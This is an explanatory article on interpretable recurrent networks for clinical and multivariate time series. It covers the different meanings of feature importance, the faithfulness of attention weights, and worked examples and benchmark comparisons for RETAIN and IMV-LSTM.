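# Interpretable recurrent networks for multivariate time series: how they weight time steps and variables, and whether the weights explain predictions

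## Recurrent networks, attention and three meanings of "important"

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a running summary from each step to the next. Interpretable recurrent networks for multivariate time series also produce, alongside their predictions, numbers meant to show which time steps and variables mattered. The best known are RETAIN, from 2016, which weights a patient's past medical visits and the entries in them, and IMV-LSTM, from 2019, which keeps a separate summary for each variable. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these numbers as explanations, partly because calling a time step or variable "important" can mean several different things.

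### Hourly measurements and the hidden state

A multivariate time series consists of several variables measured repeatedly over time. For a patient in intensive care, monitors and laboratories supply values such as heart rate, blood pressure and glucose, which can be arranged in a grid with one row per hour and one column per variable. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) introduced a public benchmark of such data, built from the large intensive-care database MIMIC-III. In one of its tasks, a model receives 17 physiological variables from the first 48 hours of a stay and must predict whether the patient will die in hospital, which happened in about 13% of the 21,139 stays.

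Most cells in such a grid are empty because clinicians don't draw blood every hour. Fracarolli and Riezler (2026), in *Which Model, For Which Variable?*, found a measurement in only 8.8 to 18.6% of the hourly cells across five databases and 94 variables. Harutyunyan and colleagues filled each gap with the variable's last measured value, or with a preset normal value if there was no earlier measurement. They also gave the network a yes-or-no input for each variable to mark whether its value was measured or filled in. With these markers and the coding of categories, the 17 variables become 76 numbers per hour, which form the vector xₜ for hour t.

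The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from 1997 and is the usual recurrent network for such data. It is no longer the front-runner: Fracarolli and Riezler kept an LSTM and its simpler relative, the GRU, in their pool of 14 models, but neither was the best single model on any of the five databases. An LSTM carries two vectors forward, a memory cₜ and a hidden state hₜ, the summary from which it predicts. Each hour it computes

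iₜ, fₜ, oₜ = σ(xₜW + hₜ₋₁V), with a separate W and V for each

gₜ = tanh(xₜW + hₜ₋₁V + b), again with its own W and V

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Training sets the matrices W and V and the constant b. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Of the three gate vectors, the forget gate f scales the old memory, the input gate i scales the new candidate g, and the output gate o scales what passes into the hidden state. For example, a memory entry of 2.0 with a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate of −0.4 becomes 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.6.

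The mixing happens in the products xₜW and hₜ₋₁V. Every entry of xₜW is a weighted sum of all 76 inputs, so heart rate and glucose contribute to the same number. Every entry of hₜ₋₁V is a weighted sum of the previous hidden state's entries, which are already mixtures. By hour 48, each entry of the hidden state can depend on every measurement in the stay, and none represents only heart rate or only hour 3. The mixture can't be split into fixed shares afterwards, because how much of a memory entry from hour 3 survives to hour 48 depends on a product of 45 forget gates, each of which depends on all the variables at a later hour. In *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, the paper that introduced IMV-LSTM, Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019) write that ordinary recurrent networks "blindly blend" the variables.

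### Attention as a weighted sum

Attention looked like a way out. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, devised it so that a translation network would not have to squeeze a long sentence into one vector. The network keeps the hidden state of every step, computes a score eⱼ for each, and turns the scores into attention weights with a function called softmax:

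αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

The weights are positive and sum to one. The network then multiplies each hidden state by its weight, adds the results to get a context vector c = Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ, and predicts from that vector.

Suppose a network has read three hours of data and computed scores of 2, 1 and 0 for them. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Let each hidden state be a single number, say 0.2, 0.9 and −0.5. The context is 0.133 + 0.220 − 0.045 = 0.308. The first hour has by far the largest weight, but the second hour adds the largest term to the sum, because each term also depends on the size and sign of the hidden state.

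Weights over time steps are called temporal attention. A network can compute weights over input variables, called variable attention, in the same way. Bahdanau and colleagues interpreted their weights as showing which words in the source sentence mattered more for each translated word. But they also noted that each hidden state in their network holds information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words nearby. Similarly, a large weight on hour 30 of the patient's data applies to a hidden state that may depend a good deal on hour 5.

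The designers of interpretable recurrent networks knew about this problem and changed the architecture to get round it. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) described a choice in medicine between a recurrent network that predicted well and a logistic regression whose coefficients a doctor could read. It promised accuracy comparable to the recurrent network's and interpretability comparable to the regression's. Guo and colleagues likewise wanted forecasts and importance measures from a single training process. *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) makes the same promise for a non-recurrent attention model that uses each variable's latest value, its recent slope and the time since its last measurement. It is also meant for medicine, specifically intensive-care monitoring.

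### Three claims behind one word

Guo and colleagues write that variables "differ in predictive power on the target, thereby contributing differently to the prediction". This infers a variable's contribution to one trained network's prediction from its predictive power, which is a property of the data. Barić, Fumić and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions*, make the stronger claim that one can interpret attention weights as the strength of a causal relationship between data points. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish such claims by asking, for each, what it would mean for an input to have no importance.

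*Influence on the output* is how far a trained model f's prediction moves when one input changes and the rest stay the same. An input has no influence if f(x) = f(x′) for every pair of input vectors x and x′ that differ only in that input. This definition does not involve patients or outcomes.

*Predictive usefulness* concerns the data. Raskutti and colleagues measure it as the lowest error that any model of a given class can reach without the input, minus the lowest error with it. A variable may be useful alone but add nothing once other variables are included, or the reverse. For example, if two inputs are fair coin flips and the outcome is whether they differ, neither flip alone improves on a guess, but together they determine the outcome.

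A variable is a *cause in the world* if intervening on it would change the real outcome. Fracarolli and Riezler point out that staff take measurements more often from sicker patients. So a yes-or-no marker of whether a lactate test was done may well help to predict death, and a network may well use it, but skipping the test would not make the patient healthier. Conversely, if a drug affects survival only through blood pressure, its dose is a cause but adds nothing to a prediction that already includes the blood pressure.

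The three meanings lead to different conclusions in a small example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. In a hospital-ward version, two temperature sensors, A and B, always show the same value, 0 for normal or 1 for fever, with each value occurring half the time. The trained model is f(A, B) = A. Only A influences the output. A and B are equally useful for prediction, and each adds nothing once the other is known. Neither reading has a causal effect on the patient, since changing what a sensor shows does not change the patient's temperature.

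Janzing and colleagues then computed Shapley values, a popular importance score that averages how much the expected prediction changes as one adds an input to different subsets of the others. The result depends on how one fills in the missing input. If one uses values that fit the known sensor, A and B each get ¼ for a feverish patient, although the model ignores B. If one draws from the missing input's overall distribution, regardless of the known sensor, A gets ½ and B gets 0. Janzing and colleagues hold that only the second method describes the algorithm. *True to the Model or True to the Data? (2020)* argues that the choice depends on the purpose: an applicant who wants to know why a model made its prediction needs scores that are true to the model, while a biologist looking for relationships in nature needs scores that are true to the data. The two methods agree when the inputs are independent.

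Even after choosing one meaning of "important", duplicate inputs can make importance ambiguous. The model f(A, B) = ½A + ½B gives every real patient the same prediction as f(A, B) = A, but in the first model both sensors have influence. The two models fit any ward data equally well, and which one training produces may depend on the random starting point. *The Attribution Impossibility (2026)* proves that when inputs are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Exact copies are rare in a hospital, but near copies, such as systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure, are common. Raskutti and colleagues simulated pairs of nearly identical inputs whose average determined the outcome. Measures of a function's sensitivity gave both inputs in each pair high importance. A measure that dropped one input and refitted the model gave hardly any importance to either,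 because the remaining input supplied nearly the same information.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what influenced the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers often confused the two, and used a hypothetical system to show the harm. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answer.

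They therefore argued that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility, since someone who could tell by looking whether it was faithful would not need it. They also warned that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" need to be verified, and gave the example of attention, which researchers on text models were already arguing about. Every explanation simplifies, so some input will always reveal where it is unfaithful, and they proposed asking instead whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)*, a thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Joshi and Hauskrecht assess plausibility and faithfulness separately. They report that their model's attention patterns fit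 medical knowledge, which bears on plausibility, and test faithfulness by erasing attention.

The alternative to building importance scores into a network is post-hoc attribution, which computes them for a finished model from outside. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, survey the methods. The simplest uses the gradient |∂f/∂xⱼ|, the rate at which the output changes as input j moves slightly. That rate can fall almost to zero when a model is very sure of its answer, even if the input was decisive. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, such as all zeros, to the actual input x, and multiplying by the distance:

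IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xⱼ da

Ablation is cruder. One deletes an input, or overwrites it with a neutral value, and records how far the prediction shifts.

### What each kind of evidence can test

A network's equations show, without any data, the routes by which an input can influence the output and which of those routes a score leaves out. Removing an input from a trained model also measures influence, though a patient with blanked-out blood pressure may not resemble anyone in the training data. Retraining the model after the removal measures predictive usefulness instead. In the sensor example, overwriting A in the trained model ruins its predictions, but a model retrained without A predicts just as well because it can use B.

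With synthetic data, the experimenter writes the rule that generates the series and so knows which variables carry information about the target and which ones drive it in the simulation. Barić and colleagues used synthetic data for this reason. Such data can test which variables influence the network's predictions only on the assumption that the network learned the same rule, and a network can predict well using a variable that is merely correlated with the true driver.

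Altering the attention weights shows whether the output depends on them. Two networks can make the same predictions with different weights, and both sets of weights can still be faithful explanations. For example, if one model uses sensor A and another uses sensor B, a faithful explanation should differ between them even if they agree on every patient. The common argument that the weights cannot be faithful in such cases rests on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified but did not endorse, that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way.

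Case studies and expert approval test plausibility. They can catch a model that relies on something absurd, but a doctor's agreement that blood pressure matters is little evidence that the model relies on it. None of these methods is enough to identify real-world causes from ordinary hospital records. *xplainfi (2026)*, a software package for error-based importance measures, comes with a warning that such scores do not imply a causal effect. Raskutti and colleagues note that association and causation coincide if the variable's values are assigned at random, as in a randomised trial. Treatments in intensive care don't meet this condition, because doctors choose them based on how ill the patient is.

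## RETAIN: two sets of attention weights over a patient's visits

RETAIN's input is a list of a patient's past visits, with the diagnosis, medication and procedure codes recorded at each one. Choi and colleagues grouped the many thousands of possible codes into 615 variables. Visit j becomes a vector xⱼ with 615 entries, each 1 if a code from that group was recorded at the visit and 0 otherwise. The average visit in their data had about three codes, so almost every entry is 0. The equations also work with continuous measurements such as blood pressure, but the paper's experiments used only codes.

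### Five steps from codes to a prediction

The first step turns each visit into a shorter vector, called an embedding:

vⱼ = W_emb xⱼ

The matrix W_emb has one column for each of the 615 variables and, in the final heart-failure model, 128 rows. Because xⱼ contains only ones and zeros, vⱼ is the sum of the columns for the codes at that visit.

In the second step, a recurrent network reads the embeddings from the newest visit to the oldest and produces a hidden state gⱼ at each. A weighted sum of that state's entries gives the visit a score, and softmax turns the scores of all T visits into attention weights:

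eⱼ = w_α · gⱼ + b_α

α₁, …, α_T = softmax(e₁, …, e_T)

The third step uses another recurrent network, with its own parameters, which reads the visits in the same order and produces hidden states hⱼ. From each of these the model computes a whole vector of weights:

βⱼ = tanh(W_β hⱼ + b_β)

This vector has as many entries as the embedding, each between −1 and 1. Unlike the α weights, they don't sum to one, and a negative entry reverses the sign of whatever it multiplies. The fourth step multiplies each embedding by both kinds of weight and adds up the results, and the fifth makes the prediction:

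c = Σⱼ αⱼ βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ

ŷ = softmax(Wc + b)

For a single yes-or-no outcome such as heart failure, the function σ from the LSTM's gates replaces the final softmax and gives a probability.

Choi and colleagues call α the visit-level attention and β the variable-level attention. The second name is a little loose, because the entries of β weight the 128 coordinates of the embedding, not the 615 codes. Two codes at the same visit share α and β, so their contributions to the prediction differ only through their columns in W_emb.

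### Why the recurrence stays in the weights

Choi and colleagues describe RETAIN as the inverse of standard attention, in which the weights multiply hidden states that already combine information from several visits. RETAIN's weights multiply the vector vⱼ, which contains only the codes of visit j, so a weight on visit 30 applies to that visit alone. The order of events can affect the prediction only through α and β.

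Similarly, the embedding is linear so that it splits into one term per code. Choi and colleagues mention that a small neural network could replace it, but a nonlinear embedding would generally not split this way. One could still calculate how much a visit added to the output, but not how much each diagnosis within it added.

The RETAIN paper gives two reasons for reading the visits backwards. The first is an analogy with doctors, who look at the latest notes first and then work back through the file. The second is computational. If the model makes a new prediction after every visit, a network reading forwards would give the first visit the same score e₁ and the same β₁ each time, because it computes them from that visit alone. Recent visits also often need more weight than old ones, so a forward network would have to produce higher and higher scores as the record grew, which is unstable for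 long records.

Because RETAIN processes visits in reverse order, the hidden state for a visit reflects that visit and all later ones, but none before it. A heart-valve diagnosis in June can therefore change the β that the model applies to a visit in January. The β for the most recent visit depends only on that visit.

### The contribution score

A large α picks out a visit, but as Choi and colleagues put it, this "informs which visit is influential in prediction but not why". To get down to single codes, they substitute the earlier steps into the last one. Since vⱼ = Σₖ xⱼₖ W_emb[:,k], where W_emb[:,k] is the column for code k,

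Wc + b = Σⱼ αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ) + b = Σⱼ Σₖ αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ W_emb[:,k]) xⱼₖ + b

Each term in the double sum belongs to one code at one visit. That term is the contribution score:

ωⱼₖ = αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ W_emb[:,k]) xⱼₖ

When there are several possible outcomes, W has a row for each, so each code gets one score per outcome. A code absent from a visit has xⱼₖ = 0, so its score is zero.

Suppose a patient has two visits and the embedding has only two entries. The older visit has a code for a skin complaint. The newer one has codes for high blood pressure and for a diuretic. Let W = (2, 1) and b = −1.5, and suppose the recurrent networks give the older visit α = 0.2 and β = (0.5, −0.5), and the newer one α = 0.8 and β = (0.8, −0.5).

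| Code | Column of W_emb | β ⊙ column | W times the result | Score, after multiplying by α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin complaint (older visit) | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| High blood pressure (newer visit) | (1.5, 0.4) | (1.2, −0.2) | 2.20 | 1.76 |
| Diuretic (newer visit) | (−0.5, 1.0) | (−0.4, −0.5) | −1.30 | −1.04 |

The scores sum to 0.87. Adding the bias gives −0.63, which σ converts to a risk of 35%. Running the five steps forwards gives the same sum, since the context vector is (0.74, −0.61) and 2 × 0.74 − 0.61 = 0.87. At the newer visit, one code raises the score and the other lowers it, which the visit's α of 0.8 does not show.

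The scores plus the bias equal the model's output before σ or softmax for any patient and any trained RETAIN model. They don't add up this way on the probability scale. In the example, the blood-pressure score of 1.76 raises the risk from 8% to 35%. For a patient whose other codes put the risk at 95%, the same score would raise it only to 99%.

Written this way, RETAIN looks much like a logistic regression, except that its two recurrent networks compute new coefficients for each patient instead of using one coefficient per variable for everybody. Choi and colleagues hold those coefficients fixed "as the attention of doctors" when they interpret the scores, so the scores leave out any effect that a code has by changing the weights.

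### Heart-failure prediction at Sutter Health

Choi and colleagues tested the model on eight years of records from Sutter Health, an American health system, covering 263,683 patients and about 14.4 million visits. The main task was to predict a heart-failure diagnosis from the preceding 18 months of codes. They found 3,884 patients with the diagnosis and 28,903 controls, matched by sex, age and location. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen case a higher risk than a randomly chosen control, and is 0.5 for a model that guesses.

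RETAIN reached an AUC of 0.8705, compared with 0.8706 for a plain two-layer recurrent network and 0.7900 for a logistic regression. The standard errors for the first two were about 0.008, so the experiment shows no difference between them. The logistic regression received only a count of each code, with no information about order. A neural network with one hidden layer received the same counts and scored 0.8256, so combining codes nonlinearly closes somewhat under half of the gap between the regression and RETAIN.

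Choi and colleagues also tried two networks that put scalar attention weights on recurrent hidden states. The AUC was 0.8624 when the weights were computed in the standard way and 0.8717, slightly above RETAIN's, when a reversed recurrent network computed them. The β vectors therefore brought no measurable gain in accuracy over the better of these networks. RETAIN's advantage was that it broke predictions down by code with no measurable loss of accuracy, though it took about 30 passes through the training data to converge, compared with 10 for the plain network.

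On a second task, predicting the diagnoses at a patient's next visit, the plain network did slightly better than RETAIN. Its top five predictions included 55.2% of the actual diagnoses on average, compared with 54.3% for RETAIN and 43.2% for logistic regression.

Choi and colleagues evaluated RETAIN's explanations only by inspecting contribution scores for one heart-failure patient and two edited versions of that patient's record. They found the scores medically sensible. They did not test over many patients whether the codes with the highest scores had the most influence on the output, or compare the scores with those from any other method.

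### Timestamps and RetainEX

The five steps use the order of the visits but not the time between them. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues attach a timestamp to each embedding before it enters the two recurrent networks, but leave it out of the sum in step four. The timestamp can then affect the weights, and the prediction can still be split into contributions from individual codes. Using the logarithm of the days since the first visit as the timestamp raised the heart-failure AUC by 0.003.

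In *RetainVis*, Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2018) built a visual tool for doctors and medical researchers around RetainEX, a modified version of RETAIN. Its recurrent networks read the record in both directions and take three versions of the interval Δt between visits as input: Δt itself, 1/Δt and 1/log(e + Δt). RetainEX also has two embedding matrices where RETAIN has one. The first provides the input to the networks that compute α and β, and the second provides the vectors that those weights multiply. The contribution score has the same form as in RETAIN, with columns from the second matrix.

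The second matrix is there to let users edit the explanations. A doctor can add or delete codes, move a visit to another date and see how the predicted risk changes. The doctor can also mark scores as too low or too high. The software then adjusts the second matrix to reduce exp(−s₊ + s₋), where s₊ is the sum of the scores to raise and s₋ the sum of those to lower. This takes 10 to 20 small steps and less than a second. The α and β weights don't change, but the scores of every other patient with the same codes do, because all patients share the matrix.

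After such an edit, the scores still add up exactly to the output, but their agreement with the doctor's opinion is no longer evidence, because the doctor's edit produced it. Kwon and colleagues retrained the model on two misclassified patients and reported that the mean predicted risk in a test set rose from 0.812 to 0.814. They count this as better performance, but a higher average risk does not by itself mean higher accuracy.

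In Kwon and colleagues' experiments on Korean health-insurance records, RetainEX predicted better than RETAIN, raising the AUC for heart failure from 0.905 to 0.954. Most of the gain remained when the model did not use time intervals (0.946). They credit this gain to the second embedding matrix, but that version also processed the records in both directions, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

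### Accuracy on other data

RETAIN's AUC for predicting heart failure varies widely between datasets. *Neural-signature methods for structured EHR prediction* compares an AUC of 0.951 on British records, which included primary care and demographic data, with two results from a large collection of American hospitals. RETAIN scored 0.769 on the American data when it had only diagnosis codes and a balanced sample with 14,500 cases, and 0.822 with medications, surgery and demographics added and 152,790 cases. The studies also defined their patients and outcomes differently, so these figures are weak evidence about the architecture. Comparisons with other models on the same data are more useful.

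Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A comprehensive benchmark for COVID-19 predictive modeling using electronic health records*, compared 18 models on patients with COVID-19. The inputs were mostly laboratory values and vital signs, so this tests the models on multivariate time series more directly than diagnosis codes would. RETAIN performed about as well as a GRU on 361 patients from Tongji Hospital in China and worse on 4,255 patients from the Spanish HM hospitals, but the differences were smaller than the variation between test folds. On the Spanish data, each training pass took 60 seconds for RETAIN and 7 for the GRU. One likely reason is that the task required a prediction at every time step, and RETAIN computes a new set of weights for each prediction.

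In *PyHealth 2.0*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained the models in their software toolkit for 20 passes each, using default settings without tuning. RETAIN did worse than a plain recurrent network on seven of eight hospital tasks, usually by a small margin, but came first among five models at predicting deaths in the multi-hospital eICU database. Twenty passes may have been too few for RETAIN, which had needed about 30 on the Sutter data.

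*Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) compares RETAIN with transformers, the non-recurrent networks behind current language models. The paper's own model, BERT-LER, was pretrained on roughly half of a database of 75 million patients. On 14 tasks from a public benchmark, RETAIN never beat the stronger pretrained models by more than the statistical uncertainty, and it often trailed them by a wide margin. Much of this gap may be due to the pretraining.

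One of their asthma tasks was to predict which patients with controlled asthma would lose control of it, with 19,575 patients for training. RETAIN's AUC was 0.593, against 0.594 for a logistic regression and 0.647 for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Neither of these had any pretraining, and both had access to the same laboratory values, so RETAIN's weak result is harder to attribute to either factor. On the other two asthma tasks, RETAIN did worse than the logistic regression. Its large lead over regression in the 2016 paper evidently depended on the data.

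| Task | Source | RETAIN | Plain recurrent network | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, Sutter Health | Choi and colleagues | 0.871 | 0.871 | 0.790 (logistic regression) |
| Heart failure, Korea | Kwon and colleagues | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.954 (RetainEX) |
| Cataract, Korea | Kwon and colleagues | 0.959 | 0.953 | 0.975 (RetainEX) |
| Death from COVID-19, China | Gao and colleagues | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.971 (CatBoost, decision trees) |
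| Death from COVID-19, Spain | Gao and colleagues | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.851 (CatBoost, decision trees) |
| Death, MIMIC-IV | Wu and colleagues | 0.725 | 0.748 | 0.711 (transformer) |
| Death, eICU | Wu and colleagues | 0.684 | 0.669 | 0.670 (transformer) |
| Admission to intensive care | Du and colleagues | 0.65 | not tested | 0.84 (CLMBR, pretrained) |
| Loss of asthma control | Du and colleagues | 0.593 | not tested | 0.594 (logistic regression) |

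All the figures in the table are AUCs and are comparable only within a row. They support the claim that RETAIN predicts about as well as a plain recurrent network, though it sometimes does worse.

RETAIN and RetainEX perform respectably against recurrent networks, with one clear exception. In *Incorporating medical code descriptions for diagnosis prediction in healthcare*, RETAIN had the lowest precision and accuracy of all the approaches for diagnosis prediction on a heart-failure dataset. The paper attributes this to RETAIN's direct use of visit embeddings in the final prediction, which also makes the contribution score possible. Adding text descriptions of the codes improved RETAIN's precision by 37% and its accuracy by 42%, so poor embeddings seem to have been a large part of the problem.

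### Forecasting continuous series

RETAIN did even worse when Guo and colleagues used it to forecast continuous values. They compared it with their own IMV-LSTM and several older methods on three datasets: the output of an Italian solar power plant (PLANT), hourly air pollution in Beijing (PM2.5) and the temperature inside a building (SML). The table gives the root-mean-square error (lower is better). Elastic net is a form of linear regression that shrinks its coefficients to avoid overfitting.

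| Dataset | RETAIN | Elastic net | Random forest | Best IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLANT | 250.69 | 168.22 | 164.23 | 156.32 |
| PM2.5 | 31.12 | 26.31 | 38.84 | 24.29 |
| SML | 0.048 | 0.018 | 0.045 | 0.009 |

RETAIN had the largest error of all nine methods on the solar data, and a regularised linear regression beat it on all three datasets. Guo and colleagues suggest that models which weight their inputs by attention ignore whether a variable pushes the target up or down. This explanation doesn't fit RETAIN's equations well, because the entries of both β and W can be negative. Guo and colleagues searched over layer sizes for the neural networks they compared, so a failure to tune RETAIN is not an obvious explanation either. But they did not include an ordinary LSTM, so it is hard to tell how much of the error comes from RETAIN's restricted design and how much from using any recurrent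 network on these series.

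## IMV-LSTM: a separate hidden state for each variable

RETAIN leaves the recurrent hidden states out of its final sum so that its predictions are easy to split up. IMV-LSTM (interpretable multi-variable LSTM) does predict from hidden states, but it keeps a separate one for each variable. It is designed to forecast the next value of a target series, such as air pollution, from a window of past values of that series and of others that may help to predict it, such as wind speed and air pressure.

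### The complaint about biased attention

Guo and colleagues object that earlier networks compute attention from hidden states that already mix information from every variable. They call such attention "biased" as a measure of each variable's importance, and say the same of RETAIN's contribution scores. They don't define or measure the bias, but the objection is reasonable. If the vector that a network weights as "pressure" also contains information about the wind, it may get a large weight because of the wind. The objection applies less to RETAIN, where the mixed hidden states affect only the size of the weights.

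The remedy dates from an April 2018 workshop paper, *An Interpretable LSTM Neural Network for Autoregressive Exogenous Model* (Guo, Lin and Lu, 2018), which introduced MV-LSTM. This model reserves a block of the hidden state for each variable and computes one attention weight per block from the last time step, but has no temporal attention. Its mean absolute error was slightly lower than that of DA-RNN, an attention network from 2017, on Beijing air pollution (0.227 against 0.248) and slightly higher on a building's energy use (0.256 against 0.249).

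Two months later, *Multi-variable LSTM neural network for autoregressive exogenous model* (Guo and Lin, 2018) added temporal attention and turned the weighted sum over variables into a probability model. The 2019 paper renamed the network IMV-LSTM, added a version with separate gates and changed the training procedure.

### One row for each variable

With N variables and d numbers for each, the hidden state is a matrix of N rows and d columns. Row n at time t, written hₜⁿ, belongs to variable n. If xₜⁿ is that variable's latest value, the new candidate for its memory is

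jₜⁿ = tanh(Wⁿhₜ₋₁ⁿ + Uⁿxₜⁿ + bⁿ)

Each variable has its own Wⁿ, Uⁿ and bⁿ, so the wind-speed row takes in only wind speeds and its own previous state.

The two versions of the model differ in their gates. IMV-Tensor computes these row by row as well:

iₜⁿ, fₜⁿ, oₜⁿ = σ(Wⁿhₜ₋₁ⁿ + Uⁿxₜⁿ + bⁿ), with a separate W, U and b for each gate

IMV-Full, like MV-LSTM before it, computes the gates from all the inputs and all the rows at once:

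iₜ, fₜ, oₜ = σ(W[xₜ, hₜ₋₁¹, …, hₜ₋₁ᴺ] + b)

Both versions then update the memory and the hidden state exactly as an LSTM does.

IMV-Tensor amounts to N small LSTMs that run in parallel and share no information until the attention stage. In IMV-Full, the gates only scale the contents of each row, but a pressure reading can still affect the wind-speed row by changing how much of that row is kept.

Splitting the matrices also reduces the number of parameters. PLANT, one of the test datasets, has ten series, so with 20 numbers per series the layer has D = 200 units. An ordinary LSTM needs a 200 × 200 matrix, or 40,000 parameters, to carry its hidden state forward, while ten separate 20 × 20 matrices have 4,000. An LSTM has four such matrices, one for the candidate and one for each gate. IMV-Full splits only the candidate matrix, while IMV-Tensor splits all four.

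| | Ordinary LSTM | IMV-Full | IMV-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to one row's candidate | all variables (no separate rows) | that variable | that variable |
| Inputs to one row's gates | all variables (no separate rows) | all variables | that variable |
| Number of parameters | 4D² + 4ND + 4D | 3D² + D²/N + 3ND + 5D | 4D²/N + 8D |
| With N = 10 and D = 200 | 168,800 | 131,000 | 17,600 |

The computation per time step falls in IMV-Tensor to roughly 1/N of an ordinary LSTM's, but stays about the same in IMV-Full.

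### Mixture attention

After reading T time steps, the model has a sequence of hidden states for each variable. It first applies temporal attention to each sequence separately. Each variable has its own scoring function, which may be a small neural network. Softmax turns the scores of variable n's hidden states into weights αₜⁿ, and the weighted sum of those states is the variable's context vector gⁿ.

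The model concatenates gⁿ with the variable's last hidden state to form a summary, uⁿ = [h_Tⁿ, gⁿ]. The last hidden state therefore contributes to the forecast directly, even when its temporal weight is small.

From each summary the model makes a separate forecast of the target in the form of a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean μₙ and standard deviation sₙ. A scoring function v, the same for all variables, then sets how much each forecast counts:

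πₙ = exp(v(uⁿ)) / Σₖ exp(v(uᵏ))

These mixture weights πₙ are IMV-LSTM's variable attention. The final forecast is the weighted sum of the means:

ŷ = Σₙ πₙμₙ

Suppose a model has only two inputs, wind speed and air pressure. The wind-speed row forecasts a pollution level of 3.35 and the pressure row forecasts 5.00, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the mixture weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the final forecast is 0.6 × 3.35 + 0.4 × 5.00 = 4.01.

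The name "mixture" comes from the probability model behind this sum. The model treats the target's next value as if it were generated by picking one variable at random, with probability πₙ for variable n, and then drawing the value from that variable's Gaussian. The density of a value y is then Σₙ πₙ p(y | n), where p(y | n) is the density of variable n's Gaussian at y. The pick is unobserved and need not correspond to any real event.

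In IMV-Tensor, μₙ and the score v(uⁿ) both depend on variable n alone, so the variables interact only through the softmax. This rules out some predictions. In the earlier example of two coin flips, the outcome is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The forecast exceeds one half only if Σₙ exp(v(uⁿ))(μₙ − ½) is positive. This sum has one term for each coin, so its total over the two cases where the coins differ equals its total over the two cases where they match. Training therefore can't make the sum positive whenever the coins differ and negative whenever they match. IMV-Full doesn't have this limit because its gates take both coins as input. Guo and colleagues suggest giving interactions between variables their own rows, but leave this to future work.

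### How training produces the importance vectors

Each forecast has its own mixture weights πₙ. Guo and colleagues also wanted a single importance vector I for the whole training set, with one entry per variable and entries that sum to one. They decided against averaging the mixture weights to get it, because histograms of the weights for three PLANT variables at two points in training did not clearly separate important variables from unimportant ones.

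Instead they average a posterior, which is the probability that each variable was the one picked, given what the target turned out to be:

qₙ = πₙ p(y | n) / Σₖ πₖ p(y | k)

Suppose the pollution level in the example turns out to be 5.00. The pressure row's forecast was exactly right, and its bell curve has a height, or likelihood, of about 0.4 at that value. The wind-speed row's forecast was 1.65 too low, so its likelihood is about 0.1.

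| | Mixture weight | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.22 = 0.27 |
| Air pressure | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.22 = 0.73 |

Wind speed had the larger weight in the forecast, but pressure has a posterior probability of nearly three quarters. The importance vector is the average of these posteriors over all M training windows, I = (1/M) Σₘ qₘ. Each posterior depends on the true value y, which the network doesn't have when it makes a forecast. A variable therefore scores highly if the network gave it weight and the variable's own forecast was close to y, so I partly measures how useful the variable is for prediction.

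Training follows a scheme called expectation–maximisation, or EM, which alternates between guessing the hidden picks and improving the model. For each batch of data, the procedure first computes the posteriors with the network fixed. It then holds the posteriors fixed and reduces the loss

−Σₘ Σₙ qₙ [log p(y | n) + log πₙ + log Iₙ]

where q, π and y all refer to window m. The first two terms train the network. In the example, they push the mixture weight of pressure up from 0.4 towards 0.73 and move the wind-speed forecast towards 5.00. The third term is smallest when I equals the average posterior, so no gradient descent is needed for it.

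In the procedure Guo and colleagues set out, the third term does not affect the network, although they describe it as a regulariser that encourages individual windows to follow the global pattern. Once the posteriors are fixed, the term contains no network parameters, and the formula for the posteriors does not include I. The vector I is therefore only a running record. Guo and Lin had computed the same average for MV-LSTM after training it to maximise the likelihood directly. If one recomputes the posteriors before every gradient step, the first two terms have the same gradient as that likelihood, so the two papers' methods train a given network in the same way.

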